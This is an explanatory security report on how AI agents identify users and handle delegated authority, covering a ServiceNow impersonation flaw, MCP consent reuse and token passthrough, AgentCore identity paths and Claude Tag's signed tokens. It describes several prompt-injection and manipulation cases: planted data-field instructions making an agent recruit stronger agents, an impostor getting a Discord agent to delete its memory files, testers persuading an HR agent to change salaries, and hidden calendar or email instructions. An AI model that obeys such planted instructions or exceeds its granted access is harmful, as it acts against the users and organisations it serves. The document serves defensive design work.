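The disagreement is clearest in an exchange on the forum Hacker News. In *Analysis of ServiceNow's AI Vulnerability (85% of Fortune 500 Affected)*, the developer abdelfane saw an industry-wide pattern of adding AI agents to older login systems. A commenter answered that the AI angle was "incidental", since ServiceNow had simply added an unsecured API. abdelfane, who was promoting an identity system for agents, conceded the technical point but replied that the agents had brought the power to create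 data anywhere. The old chatbot could take only a narrow set of actions, and its login system was never designed to control anything so powerful. The commenter replied that APIs have always been for programs, and that an API does not become insecure because some of those programs are supposedly intelligent.

The commenter seems right about the cause. Conventional code matched the email address and chose the account before any language model read the message. The model received false information that it was working for an administrator, with nothing to suggest otherwise, and a more careful model would have received the same information. abdelfane has the stronger argument about the damage, and AppOmni's own assessment of the risk without agents supports it. ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's excessive privileges better than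 the missing identity check.

In other incidents, the model did make the mistake. In one case study, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested an agent that took instructions over the chat service Discord. When an impostor adopted the owner's display name in an existing channel, the agent checked the Discord user ID and noticed the deception. In a new private channel, it relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation, and deleted its own memory files on the impostor's orders. Software that compared the sender's user ID with the owner's before passing on each message would have prevented this too.

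Checking identity does not help when the agent misjudges what a request allows. ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, disclosed that the company's own testers had talked a human resources AI agent into changing employees' salaries (Cross, 2026, *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*). The agent was meant for routine requests. Cross attributes the result to a gap in permissions, since an agent without the right to change salaries could not have been persuaded to change them.

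AppOmni had also shown that a low-ranking ServiceNow user could plant instructions in a data field, where a higher-ranking colleague's agent would later read and follow them. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the planted text could lead the agent to recruit more powerful agents, even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow called the underlying behaviour intentional and clarified its documentation. In this attack, the platform can identify the colleague correctly and still carry out the low-ranking user's instructions.

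### Repairs and their limits

ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the agent that could create records in any table. These changes stopped the attack Costello had demonstrated, but he describes them as point-in-time fixes. Customers can build equally powerful agents, and their own channels or those of other suppliers may still accept an email address alone as proof of identity.

AppOmni's main recommendation is to require a second factor when someone links an account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. The script that links the accounts also has to carry out the check, so changing the setting alone isn't enough. ServiceNow already had stronger methods for other channels. It documents a setup with a PIN and an authenticator app for text messages. Users of messaging applications can link their accounts by authenticating to ServiceNow (ServiceNow, 2026).

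A flaw in Sentry, a tool that developers use to track software errors, shows what a linking step has to verify. When someone first logged in through an outside provider with an existing user's email address, Sentry asked whether to link the new login to the existing account. According to *AuraForge* (2026), the faulty code checked only that the address belonged to a real account. Sentry should have accepted the confirmation only from someone already logged in to that account. The mistake is easy to repeat. In four attempts at this step, AI coding agents checked that someone was logged in but not that this person owned the account. With that check, a stranger logged in to their own account could have attached their login to Alice's account.

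Secure linking establishes once that a chat account belongs to Alice. ServiceNow still relies on the channel to identify which chat account sent each later message, so someone who stole the channel's secret could probably pose as any user who had already linked. Each customer therefore needs its own secret and a way to replace it. A second factor also needs a person to respond, but ServiceNow built the new channels for outside agents, which may call at night when nobody is present. Such an agent could have its own account with narrow permissions, or it could provide a signed statement about the user from a party that had authenticated them.

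AppOmni also advises companies to review agents before using them and to switch off those they no longer need because, Costello says, an active agent can be open to abuse even if nobody has deployed it to a channel. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. These precautions reduce what an impostor can do, but some companies will want an agent that creates accounts and assigns roles. For those actions, Marlow could require an administrator to approve each change in ServiceNow itself, after logging in with a second factor.

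## Servers that connect agents to tools: consent and forwarded tokens in MCP

ServiceNow attached conversations to a user's account without asking the user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to outside tools and data, normally involves the user's approval. But in the confused-deputy case that its security guidance describes, the user approves one program and a stranger's program uses that approval.

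Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The newest specification dates from 28 July 2026.

### The parties to a connection

Suppose that Alice wants trip-desk to manage her Larkspur bookings through an MCP server called Tripbridge. The connection has five parties:

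- Alice, the user, whose bookings they are;
- the agent application that runs trip-desk, which contains an MCP client, the component that sends requests to MCP servers;
- Tripbridge, the MCP server, which offers tools such as "list trips" and "cancel trip";
- an authorisation server, which issues tokens for Tripbridge;
- Larkspur, the outside service that holds the bookings.

In the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP server is the receiving service. If trip-desk calls Tripbridge without a token, Tripbridge rejects the request and returns the location of its authorisation server. The application registers there, if it hasn't already, and opens Alice's browser so she can sign in and approve. The authorisation server then sends her browser to the application's redirect address with a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token. The redirect address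 therefore determines who receives the code.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server running as a program on the user's own computer gets its credentials from its environment instead.

### Why the server ends up in the middle

An agent application may connect to servers its developers have never heard of, so it can't register with every authorisation server in advance. MCP originally relied on dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself on the spot and receives a client ID. Few companies' existing authorisation servers allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 it tested did. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) notes that Microsoft's Entra ID doesn't support it.

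Many developers therefore have the MCP server run its own authorisation server. Any agent application can register with Tripbridge's, but Tripbridge's developers registered it with Larkspur by hand, as a single client with one fixed ID. Larkspur can verify that a request comes from Tripbridge but not which application is behind it. AWS is in much the same position when a vendor asks for a customer's role without an external ID.

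### Whose consent, and to whom

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this arrangement can fail. With Alice and Larkspur, it goes as follows:

1. Alice connects trip-desk to Tripbridge. Larkspur asks whether Tripbridge may use her account, she agrees, and Larkspur stores a cookie in her browser to remember her answer.
2. A stranger registers a new application with Tripbridge and gives a redirect address that the stranger controls.
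3. The stranger sends Alice a link that starts the approval process for the new application, and she clicks it.
4. Tripbridge sends her browser on to Larkspur under its fixed ID. Larkspur finds the cookie and skips the question.
5. Tripbridge issues a code for the new application and sends it to the stranger's address. The stranger exchanges it for a token and can now use Tripbridge as Alice.

| Connection | Did Alice consent? | Who kept a record? |
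| --- | --- | --- |
| Tripbridge to Larkspur | Yes | Larkspur |
| Trip-desk to Tripbridge | Yes, by starting the connection | Nobody |
| Stranger's application to Tripbridge | No | Nobody |

Tripbridge is the confused deputy. It has authority over Alice's Larkspur account and uses that authority for an application she never approved. Larkspur's record of her consent is correct, but that consent covered only Tripbridge. In the talk *Who's Driving?*, identity engineer Inckot describes the problem as "Agent B inherits Agent A's consent".

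The attack requires four conditions: a fixed ID, open registration, remembered consent and no proper consent step at the MCP server. The guidance focuses on the last, the one Tripbridge's developers can change without giving up the design.

### Three checks at the go-between

The first repair is to require the user's consent for each client application. Before Tripbridge sends a browser to Larkspur, it has to check whether the user has approved the application making the request. If not, it shows a page with the application's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address. Alice would then see that an unfamiliar application was asking for her bookings, and could refuse. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* likewise tells developers to add their own consent dialog if their servers pass users on to another login provider. Obsidian Security found that some servers' consent pages left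 out the application's name or the redirect address, which makes it easy to approve the wrong request.

Once Alice has approved trip-desk, a stranger could exploit her approval by starting a request with trip-desk's client ID but a different redirect address. Tripbridge must therefore reject any request whose redirect address doesn't exactly match the registered one. A looser rule might accept an address that someone else controls.

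Even with both checks, the stranger can open Tripbridge's consent page in their own browser and approve their own application. Tripbridge records the stranger's consent and responds with a link to Larkspur, which the stranger sends to Alice instead of opening. Alice never sees Tripbridge's consent page, and Larkspur skips its own.

The state check prevents this. When someone approves an application, Tripbridge generates a random value, the state, and stores it in a cookie in that person's browser. The value also goes to Larkspur and back. If it comes back in a browser without the matching cookie, Tripbridge issues no code. Each value works only once and should expire after about ten minutes. Tripbridge must not set the cookie before the person has approved, or a link could let someone skip the consent page with a valid cookie already set.

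A stranger who could plant their own cookie in Alice's browser would still get through. Obsidian Security showed how this might work on the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, but had to assume that the stranger had already taken over one of Wix's subdomains. A cookie prefix that ties the cookie to one exact host prevents a subdomain from planting it.

Agent applications also need to check which authorisation server sent a response. One application may deal with a dozen of these servers, and a dishonest one could trick it into handing over a code that an honest one had issued. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that having so many servers per client makes MCP especially prone to this attack. Under the July 2026 specification, the application must compare the issuer named in the response with the one it expected. Authorisation servers don't yet have to include the issuer, however,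 and if it is missing, the application may proceed without the check.

### The same flaw in Square and FastMCP

Obsidian Security reported flaws of this kind to several companies in July and August 2025. The payment company Square already had a consent page on its MCP server, but an attacker could approve it and then send a merchant the link that followed. If the merchant had connected to the server before, clicking the link would have given the attacker access to their transaction history and bank account details. Square's first fix restricted redirect addresses only for new registrations, so applications that were already registered could still carry out the attack. The companies had fixed the flaws by late September, and MCP's maintainers added guidance on them in November.

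FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, had the flaw several months later. According to GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026), published on 31 March, its go-between component asked for consent but did not check that the browser returning from the login provider was the one that had given it. The finder confirmed the attack only with GitHub as the provider, but judging by the code, it would probably work with any provider that skips repeat consent. The advisory does not treat skipping as a fault in the provider, since many providers have legitimate reasons for it. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw, which MITRE's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) classifies as "Confused Deputy". Developers who built servers with FastMCP could have inherited the flaw without writing any faulty code themselves.

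### Forwarded tokens

So far, trip-desk has a token issued by Tripbridge, and Tripbridge has one issued by Larkspur. The specification forbids token passthrough, in which trip-desk would send a Larkspur token and Tripbridge would forward it unchanged. An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and must not pass on the one it receives. To call Larkspur, Tripbridge needs a separate token from Larkspur's authorisation server, which it can get, for example, by exchanging the token it received from trip-desk.

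A server that accepts another service's token gives up the audience check and is open to substitution attacks.

When Tripbridge forwards a token, Larkspur may log the request as coming from trip-desk even though Tripbridge sent it, and may assume that Tripbridge has already checked the token. Tripbridge may not even be able to read the token, in which case it can't tell applications apart or set separate limits for them. A thief with a stolen token could use Tripbridge as a relay. In one case Obsidian Security describes, a company's MCP server gave applications a token that also worked on the company's internal interface, so anyone who stole the token could have bypassed the MCP server.

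According to the guidance, even a server that only relays requests may need security controls later, and these are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

Resource indicators, defined in the standard RFC 8707, bind a token to one server. The application names the MCP server's web address when it asks for approval and again when it collects the token. The authorisation server copies the address into the audience claim, and Tripbridge checks it:

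```
Request:  resource = https://mcp.tripbridge.example
Token:    "aud":     "https://mcp.tripbridge.example"
```

MCP has required applications to send this parameter since June 2025, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the binding works only if the authorisation server supports it. FastMCP's proxy ignored the parameter and issued every token for one preset address. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) describes the result as token reuse across MCP servers, which was fixed in FastMCP 2.14.2.

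An audience check does nothing against consent reuse. In the attack on Alice, Tripbridge itself issued the stranger's token, and the audience is correct.

### How common the flaws are

The most direct measurement is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, and 3,233 of them (41%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

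Another 2,428 servers used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of these in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. Of the 119, 81 acted as go-betweens to another service. The counts that bear most on consent are:

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts any redirect address at registration | 114 |
| Does not show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a redirect address that does not match the registered one | 28 |
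| Accepts altered routing details in the state | 7 |

These rates don't apply to MCP servers in general, because the researchers selected only servers that supported dynamic registration. They also had to leave out 316 servers that were behind company access controls, which probably removed some of the better-protected ones. The first row covers only one condition for the attack. A server that accepts any redirect address can still be safe if its consent page is clear and its state check works. None of the study's nine flaw types is the reuse of a remembered consent, so the study shows how often conditions for the attack occur, but not how often the complete attack would succeed.

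Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined 6,137 servers for a related failure. In 2,846 of them (46%), authorisation was either missing or stored once and reused for every caller. A server that has permission to use Alice's account may then use it for any program that can reach the server, much as Hardy's compiler used its licence for any customer. The danger is smaller if only Alice's own application can call the server than if the server is on an open network.

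The July 2026 specification removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between requests now gives the application a reference, such as a shopping cart number, which the application sends back with the next request. If a developer makes the same mistake again and treats this reference as proof of identity, anyone who guesses Alice's cart number can change her order. The guidance forbids this and recommends tying the reference to the user in the verified token.

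Token passthrough seems rarer. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and estimated that about 0.5% do it, after correcting for false alarms. The true figure may be well above that, because the scanner missed some cases. Kraishan inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two, both of them token passthrough.

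### What implementers object to

Developers complain that MCP's rules force them to build the go-between. Obot's *Dangerous MCP OAuth Shortcuts are Ruining Security* describes this layer as "written under deadline, tested inconsistently" and maintained by whoever has time. Square's and FastMCP's records support the complaint.

MCP's maintainers have responded with a different method of registration, the Client ID Metadata Document. An application's ID is the web address of a document in which its developer lists its name and redirect addresses. Larkspur's authorisation server could read that document and deal with trip-desk directly, so Tripbridge would no longer need its second role. The method also gives better evidence of who the application is, because a stranger who could name their application "trip-desk" under dynamic registration can't publish a document on Fernhill's domain.

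The new method requires the authorisation server to fetch data from an address that a stranger supplied, and without precautions the stranger could direct the server to a company's internal systems. The method also can't stop one program on Alice's computer from posing as another if the redirect address is on that computer. In Obsidian Security's tests, only 3 of 78 MCP authorisation servers supported it. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it for compatibility, with at least twelve months' notice before any removal, so go-betweens will need their consent checks for some time.

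Strict audience checks can also break legitimate connections. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes a case in which a server rejected requests because a claim in the token did not match the expected value. Developers notice this kind of fault because requests fail, but a server that accepts tokens with the wrong audience appears to work normally.

Approving every application separately is tedious in a large company, and people who see many consent pages may stop reading them. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets a company's administrators grant access centrally, and the Model Context Protocol blog now lists it as stable. At Marlow, Alice would get access to Tripbridge at her first login without seeing a consent page. Marlow would make the decision for her, which seems right for company travel but less so for a personal account.

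None of this helps an agent that runs when nobody is at a browser. The project's roadmap, updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), says that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time" and that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens instead. The project plans to work on agents' own identities and on delegation from users, but has not firmly committed to doing so. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027.

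Consent in MCP is also broad. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that the protocol standardises coarse permissions, not individual operations. Inckot gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails. If the token covers the whole mailbox, the agent can also use it to send email, perhaps because a message it read contained an instruction to do so. An MCP server can require further permission before sending anything, but once the user grants it, the token does not show which email the user wanted to send.

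## A user's token or a user's name: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

A company that runs its own agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent platform, can identify the user behind a request in two ways. Its application can pass on a signed token from the user's login system, which AWS verifies, or put the user's name in a request header, which AWS does not verify. ServiceNow's flawed channels also accepted an unverified name, but AWS documents the weakness and tells customers which controls to add.

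### One calendar request, two paths

Suppose Marlow runs an agent called planner on AgentCore. Alice uses Marlow's staff app to ask planner what is on her Google calendar tomorrow. Planner needs a Google token for her account, and AgentCore keeps such tokens in its token vault, indexed by agent and user. Anyone AgentCore takes to be Alice can therefore have planner read Alice's calendar.

AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* describes both paths. With a token, the request goes as follows:

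1. Alice signs in through Marlow's identity provider, which gives the staff app a signed token with her as the subject.
2. The app sends her question and the token to AgentCore.
3. AgentCore checks the signature, issuer and expiry, along with any audience, scope or other claims that Marlow has configured.
4. AgentCore calls GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT, which trades Alice's token for an internal one called a workload access token, and hands that to planner.
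5. Planner presents the workload token to the vault and asks for a Google token. The first time, Alice has to follow a link and consent on Google's page. After that, the vault supplies the stored token until it expires.

The workload token ties Alice's identity to planner's and works only inside AgentCore, as AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. Planner cannot use it to ask for Bob's tokens.

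On the header path, the app has no token for Alice. It signs its request with Marlow's AWS credentials and puts "alice" in the X-Amzn-Bedrock-AgentCore-Runtime-User-Id header. AWS verifies the app's signature and permissions, then uses that string to create a workload token through GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId. The remaining steps are the same, and the vault looks for the Google token stored under planner and "alice".

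Suppose the staff app copies the user's name from a form field, and Bob types "alice". The vault gives planner Alice's Google token, and Bob reads her calendar. The header path keeps users' tokens separate only if the app names the right user, although according to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, one user's tokens can never serve another user's request. On the token path, Bob would need a signed token with Alice as its subject to do the same.

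| | Token path | Header path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence that the user is Alice | The identity provider's signature | The app's statement |
| Who must name the user correctly | The identity provider | The app, and any other program with permission to send the header |
| Who decides which programs may name a user | Marlow, by choosing which issuer to trust | Marlow's administrators, through AWS permissions |
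| What AWS still cannot verify | Whether Alice asked for this | Whether Alice is involved at all |

Marlow has to trust its app to some extent on the token path too. The app holds Alice's token and could use it to request her calendar without her knowledge until the token expires, which is after an hour by default if Marlow uses Amazon's Cognito login service. AgentCore also does not check which user a session belongs to, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, so Marlow's software has to keep track of this. If the app let Bob supply the ID of Alice's session, he might get into her conversation using his own valid token.

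### Why AWS keeps the header

AWS gives two reasons for the header. Some companies have their own system of user IDs and establish who the user is before a request reaches AgentCore. Others are building a prototype and don't have an identity provider's token yet. AWS recommends the token for a live system with an identity provider.

Customers who use the header must apply four controls. One is a separate permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser, which a program needs in addition to the ordinary permission to call the agent. AWS tells customers to give it only to trusted callers and to limit it to particular agents. The permission does not limit which users a caller can name, so the staff app could still name anyone at Marlow.

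The rule that the user ID must come from the authenticated caller would have stopped Bob. For example, the staff app could verify Alice's login itself and copy the ID from the subject of her login token, ignoring anything she typed. But this check runs in Marlow's code, and AgentCore receives the same string whether or not the check ran.

AWS also requires customers to log which authenticated caller supplied which user ID. The log would expose a program that had no reason to supply Alice's ID. It would help less against Bob, because the staff app supplies Alice's ID whenever she uses it, and the log entry for his request would look like one of hers.

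The fourth control is to deny the header wherever an agent doesn't need it. An explicit denial in AWS overrides any permission, so an administrator who later grants broad access won't accidentally allow the header again. For agents that always have a token for the user, AWS recommends also denying GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId, the call that the header relies on.

These controls make the header much safer than ServiceNow's channels were. A stranger needed an email address and a secret shared by all customers to use those channels, but would need AWS credentials with a specific permission for Marlow's agent to use the header. The remaining risk is that Marlow's own app becomes a confused deputy.

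### Trading Alice's token for another

Suppose instead that Marlow keeps its calendars on an internal server that trusts the same login system. Alice has already signed in, so a second consent page would add little. But her token's audience is planner, so the calendar server should reject it.

Token exchange solves this problem. It has been generally available in AgentCore since April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). Under RFC 8693, the standard by Jones and colleagues, the client sends an authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user, and may add an actor token, which represents the agent. It can also specify the target service and the scope it needs. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.

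Alice's token might contain these claims before the exchange:

```
{ "iss":   "https://login.marlow.example",
  "aud":   "planner",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "scope": "agent.use",
  "exp":   1796468400 }
```

The calendar server would then receive a token with these:

```
{ "iss":   "https://login.marlow.example",
  "aud":   "https://calendar.marlow.example",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "act":   { "sub": "planner" },
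  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp":   1796465400 }
```

The new token still has Alice as its subject and adds planner in the actor claim. It works only at the calendar server and expires 50 minutes before the original.

How narrow the result is depends on what the client requests. If a request lists several scopes and services, the standard treats it as a request for every scope at every service, so listing three scopes and four services requests twelve combinations. Planner should request one scope at the calendar server, and another token for anything else it needs.

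The authorisation server also has to decide whether planner may act for Alice. It can check her original token for a "may_act" claim that names planner as an authorised actor, or it can apply its own policy. Jones and colleagues warn against skipping client authentication, because anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for tokens to other services.

AWS says the exchanged token carries both the user's identity and the agent's, but whether it has an actor claim depends on the configuration. AWS's example with Salesforce, a customer database service, sends no actor token. Neither does the example with the login provider Okta in HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents*, a copy of a guide by AWS employees. Under the standard, an exchange without an actor token can only produce impersonation.

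Okta's token records the client that performed the exchange in its "cid" claim. In the guide, that client is AgentCore's registration with Okta, so the receiving service could not tell apart two agents that share the registration. Other products distinguish between agents. WSO2's identity software has each agent sign in and present its own token as the actor token. Auth0 identifies the agent in the actor claim and nests the application that started the request inside that claim.

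### Three designs for an agent with many tenants

The guide's example is TravelBot, a booking agent that serves users from two companies, Acme and Globex, each with its own booking service. To identify a user to these services, TravelBot could sign in as itself and name the user in a header, forward the token it received from the user, or exchange that token for one made for the booking service.

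| What the booking service learns | User named in a header | Forwarded token | Exchanged token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Asserted by the agent | Proven | Proven |
| The agent | Proven by its own credential | At most, the application that first obtained the token | Proven, if the token has an actor or client claim that identifies it |
| Whether the token is for this service | Yes, but it is the agent's token | Only if agent and service share an audience | Yes |
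| What a hijacked agent could reach | Any user of any tenant | Users whose tokens it holds, at every service that accepts those tokens | Users whose tokens it holds, at services where it may exchange them |

HKU SPACE's guide calls the header design a textbook confused-deputy problem, because every booking service has to trust the agent completely. Forwarding the user's token proves who the user is, but the token usually fails the audience check, which is one reason MCP forbids its servers to forward tokens. The guide allows forwarding only for a single-tenant agent whose incoming token already has the right audience.

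With exchange, AgentCore requests a token from Acme's authorisation server whose audience is Acme's booking service. If someone presents that token to Globex's service, the service rejects it before any booking code runs. Acme's service stores each booking under the tenant and the token's subject and searches by the same two values, so TravelBot can't get another user's bookings by putting a different name in its request.

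Exchange also takes the most work to set up. Each tenant's authorisation server must trust the one that signed the user's original token, which is harder to arrange between separate organisations than inside one company. The Okta version also requires customers to switch off a protection that ties a token to a key held by its rightful owner. A thief can therefore use an exchanged token until it expires, and the sample token in the guide lasts an hour. The guide gives conflicting advice on token lifetimes, recommending short ones to limit theft but also the longest acceptable one so that AgentCore can reuse tokens.

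An intruder who stole the secret AgentCore uses to exchange tokens, along with a collection of users' tokens, could exchange all of those tokens. The guide goes further and warns that anyone who steals the secret could obtain tokens for any user. That seems too strong, since the request shown in the guide also needs a signed token for that user.

### What exchange does not solve

An exchanged token can give a user more access than the tenant intended. TravelBot's developers wanted some Acme employees to view bookings but not make them. When an employee logs in, Okta checks their groups and removes scopes they aren't entitled to. During an exchange, Okta treats the request as coming from a program and skips that step, so a read-only employee's token includes the write scope. An OAuth service normally checks only the scope, which would let that employee make bookings. The developers therefore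 added a claim that Okta computes from the employee's groups, and the booking service must check that claim instead of the scope.

As in MCP, even a correct scope may be much broader than the task. For example, "calendar.read" covers Alice's whole calendar, though she asked only about tomorrow.

The token also doesn't show that the user agreed to the particular access. In an example from AWS's *Supported authentication patterns*, an administrator connects an agent to a company's human resources application once. Every employee who can sign in to the agent can then reach their own records through it, with no further consent page. The application can verify that an employee signed in to the agent, but not that the employee asked for their benefits summary.

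Exchange can happen without Alice at a browser, but it needs a valid token of hers, so AWS recommends it for work that a signed-in user has started. An overnight job would normally have no valid token to exchange. For such cases, Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get new access tokens after the original has expired. The agent then keeps authority that Alice may have forgotten about, and revoking her original token doesn't necessarily revoke the ones obtained from it.

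A night job can also run without a user. AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* documents a separate call for agents that act on no user's behalf and use their own permissions. If the job instead named Alice in the header, it could use her stored Google token for as long as the token remained valid, but the vault would have no evidence that she wanted the job done.

A compromised agent can do anything its token allows. If an invitation in Alice's calendar contains hidden instructions and planner follows them, the calendar server will receive a valid token with the right subject, actor and audience. A good design can keep the damage within Alice's own access. AgentCore helps by running each user session in a separate virtual machine. AWS also advises giving the agent's own role no more privileges than the callers who can invoke the agent. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, an agent with its role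 limited in this way could not become a confused deputy through that role.

AWS applies the same idea to a sales and finance database. The agent has no database permission of its own. It passes the user's signed login token to AWS, which returns credentials that give access to the records of that user's department for 15 minutes. Hidden instructions could make a salesperson's agent read every sales record, but AWS would refuse a request for finance records.

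The document search in the same example has weaker protection because the agent itself adds the department filter to each search, so a compromised agent could leave it out. AWS acknowledges that this control is part of the application and suggests separate document collections for customers who need stricter isolation.

### Whether the logs show the user

Teleport, a company that sells access software, argues that the default audit trail for agents on AgentCore is "almost useless for accountability". In its example, a user asks an agent to list storage buckets, and AWS's CloudTrail log records a name like "agentcore-bot" instead of the user's.

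According to AWS's documentation, CloudTrail can record users in some places. AWS says AgentCore Gateway, an optional component between agents and their tools, logs claims from the caller's token, including the subject. On the header path, customers can look for calls that include a user ID. CloudTrail also has an "onBehalfOf" field, which AWS documents for people who sign in through its IAM Identity Center.

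These records have gaps. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* states that Gateway's request logs are off by default and cost extra, though the page dates from AgentCore's preview. AWS notes that the logs omit the contents of requests and responses, so an auditor could see that Alice called a tool but not what she asked for. AWS also advises against putting personal information in the subject, so the auditor may need another system to match the value to Alice. On the header path, the log contains whatever name the app supplied, even if Bob typed "alice".

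Teleport's example concerns a later step, when the agent calls a storage service with its own role. AWS's documentation doesn't contradict Teleport about that step, and Teleport limits its claim to agents that don't pass on the user's identity. But passing it on may not be enough to show which user was behind a request. In AWS's database example, the sample code names every user's session "agent-user-session" and tags it with a department. An auditor with only the session name and tag could tell that someone in Sales had read a record, but not whether it was Alice.

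## Checking an agent's signed identity: Claude Tag and customer gateways

Marlow ran its own agent on AgentCore, and Marlow's identity provider signed the token that identified Alice. When an AI company runs the agent, the company can sign for the agent, as Fernhill did for trip-desk. Anthropic does this for Claude Tag, its agent for the workplace chat service Slack. An employee tags Claude in a channel and gives it a task. If the task needs one of the employer's systems, Claude can call that system with a token that Anthropic signs and that expires after ten minutes. The token is a platform-signed assertion, meaning that the AI platform signs a statement of which customer's agent is making the request.

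Anthropic calls the feature federated agent access. It was in public beta in December 2026, so details may still change. It is the reverse of Workload Identity Federation, in which Anthropic verifies customers' programs. Here the customer's system is the receiving service, and Anthropic doesn't review how that system checks the token.

Anthropic's *Federated cloud access*, a manual page under the feature's earlier name, sets out four ways to accept the token:

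| Connection | Who verifies Anthropic's token | What Claude's request then carries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | A service the customer runs | The token itself |
| AWS role | AWS | A signature made with temporary AWS credentials |
| Google Cloud identity | Google Cloud | A Google access token |
| Authorisation server | The customer's own OAuth server | An access token from that server |

### From the sandbox to the gateway

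Suppose that Marlow runs a gateway in front of its travel database and other internal systems, and that its employees use Claude in a Slack channel called #travel. Anthropic gives Claude a separate identity in each channel and calls each one an agent, so #travel has its own. When someone there asks for a list of next week's trips, the request travels as follows:

1. Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that exists only for that Slack thread, and sends a request to the gateway's address.
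2. The request reaches Agent Proxy, the network boundary between the sandbox and everything outside it. Agent Proxy looks for a federated connection that covers this destination and applies to #travel.
3. If there is one, Anthropic issues a token that names Marlow, the #travel agent and the gateway.
4. Agent Proxy adds the token to the request and forwards it.
5. The gateway verifies the token, decides what the #travel agent may do and queries the travel database with Marlow's own credentials.

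Neither the language model nor the sandbox receives the token, so hidden instructions in a document can't make Claude reveal it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* reports that credentials never enter the sandbox. The firm also confirmed that the sandbox can reach only permitted hosts, whether through shell commands or web fetches. Its findings cover Claude Tag's credentials in general and don't specifically address these tokens.

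Keeping the token out of the sandbox prevents theft, but a hijacked agent could still misuse the token without seeing it. The agent could send the gateway a harmful request, and Agent Proxy would attach the token as usual. The gateway therefore still has to limit what each agent can do.

Credentials can also reach the sandbox in a response. With an AWS connection, Agent Proxy holds the temporary credentials and signs Claude's requests with them. But if Marlow lets Claude call AWS's sign-in service, and the role has permission to assume a second role, Claude can request the second role's credentials. AWS returns them in an ordinary response that the sandbox can read. Anthropic suggests allowing that service for a first connection test and then removing it. For Google Cloud, Agent Proxy refuses requests that would create new keys or tokens unless the customer turns this protection off. Anthropic's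 *Limits for federated cloud access* describes the protection as best effort and no replacement for narrow permissions.

Federated connections don't work in one-to-one direct messages with Claude if the person has connected their own Claude account. These conversations run under that person's account, so there is no agent identity to put in the token.

### What Anthropic signs

Anthropic's *Identity token reference* lists the token's claims. With invented values, the token for the #travel request might contain:

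```
{ "iss": "https://identity.anthropic.com/agents",
  "sub": "wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_marlow/agent/cagt_travel",
  "aud": ["https://gateway.marlow.example"],
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "nbf": 1796464785,
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "jti": "R7WBH5QZ",
  "tenant":   "org_marlow",
  "agent_id": "cagt_travel",
  "profile_id": "capp_internal",
  "platform": "slack",
  "slack_workspace_id": "T01MARLOW",
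  "slack_channel_id":   "C01TRAVEL" }
```

| Claim | Meaning | How the gateway should use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iss | The issuer, Anthropic's agent identity service | Require an exact match, including the path "/agents" |
| sub | The customer organisation and the agent | Base the access decision on it |
| aud | The destination | Require the gateway's own address |
| iat, nbf, exp | Issue time, start of validity (15 seconds before issue) and expiry (ten minutes after issue) | Refuse an expired token |
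| jti | A unique ID for the token | Expect to see it more than once |
| tenant, agent_id | The two parts of the subject again | Use them in place of the subject if that is easier |
| profile_id | The group of connections that this one belongs to | Treat it as information only |
| platform and the two Slack IDs | Where in Slack the request came from | If a rule needs the Slack IDs, refuse tokens without them |

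The token may also contain claims that Anthropic uses for its own audits. The gateway must ignore any claim that the reference doesn't list, because Anthropic may add or drop such claims.

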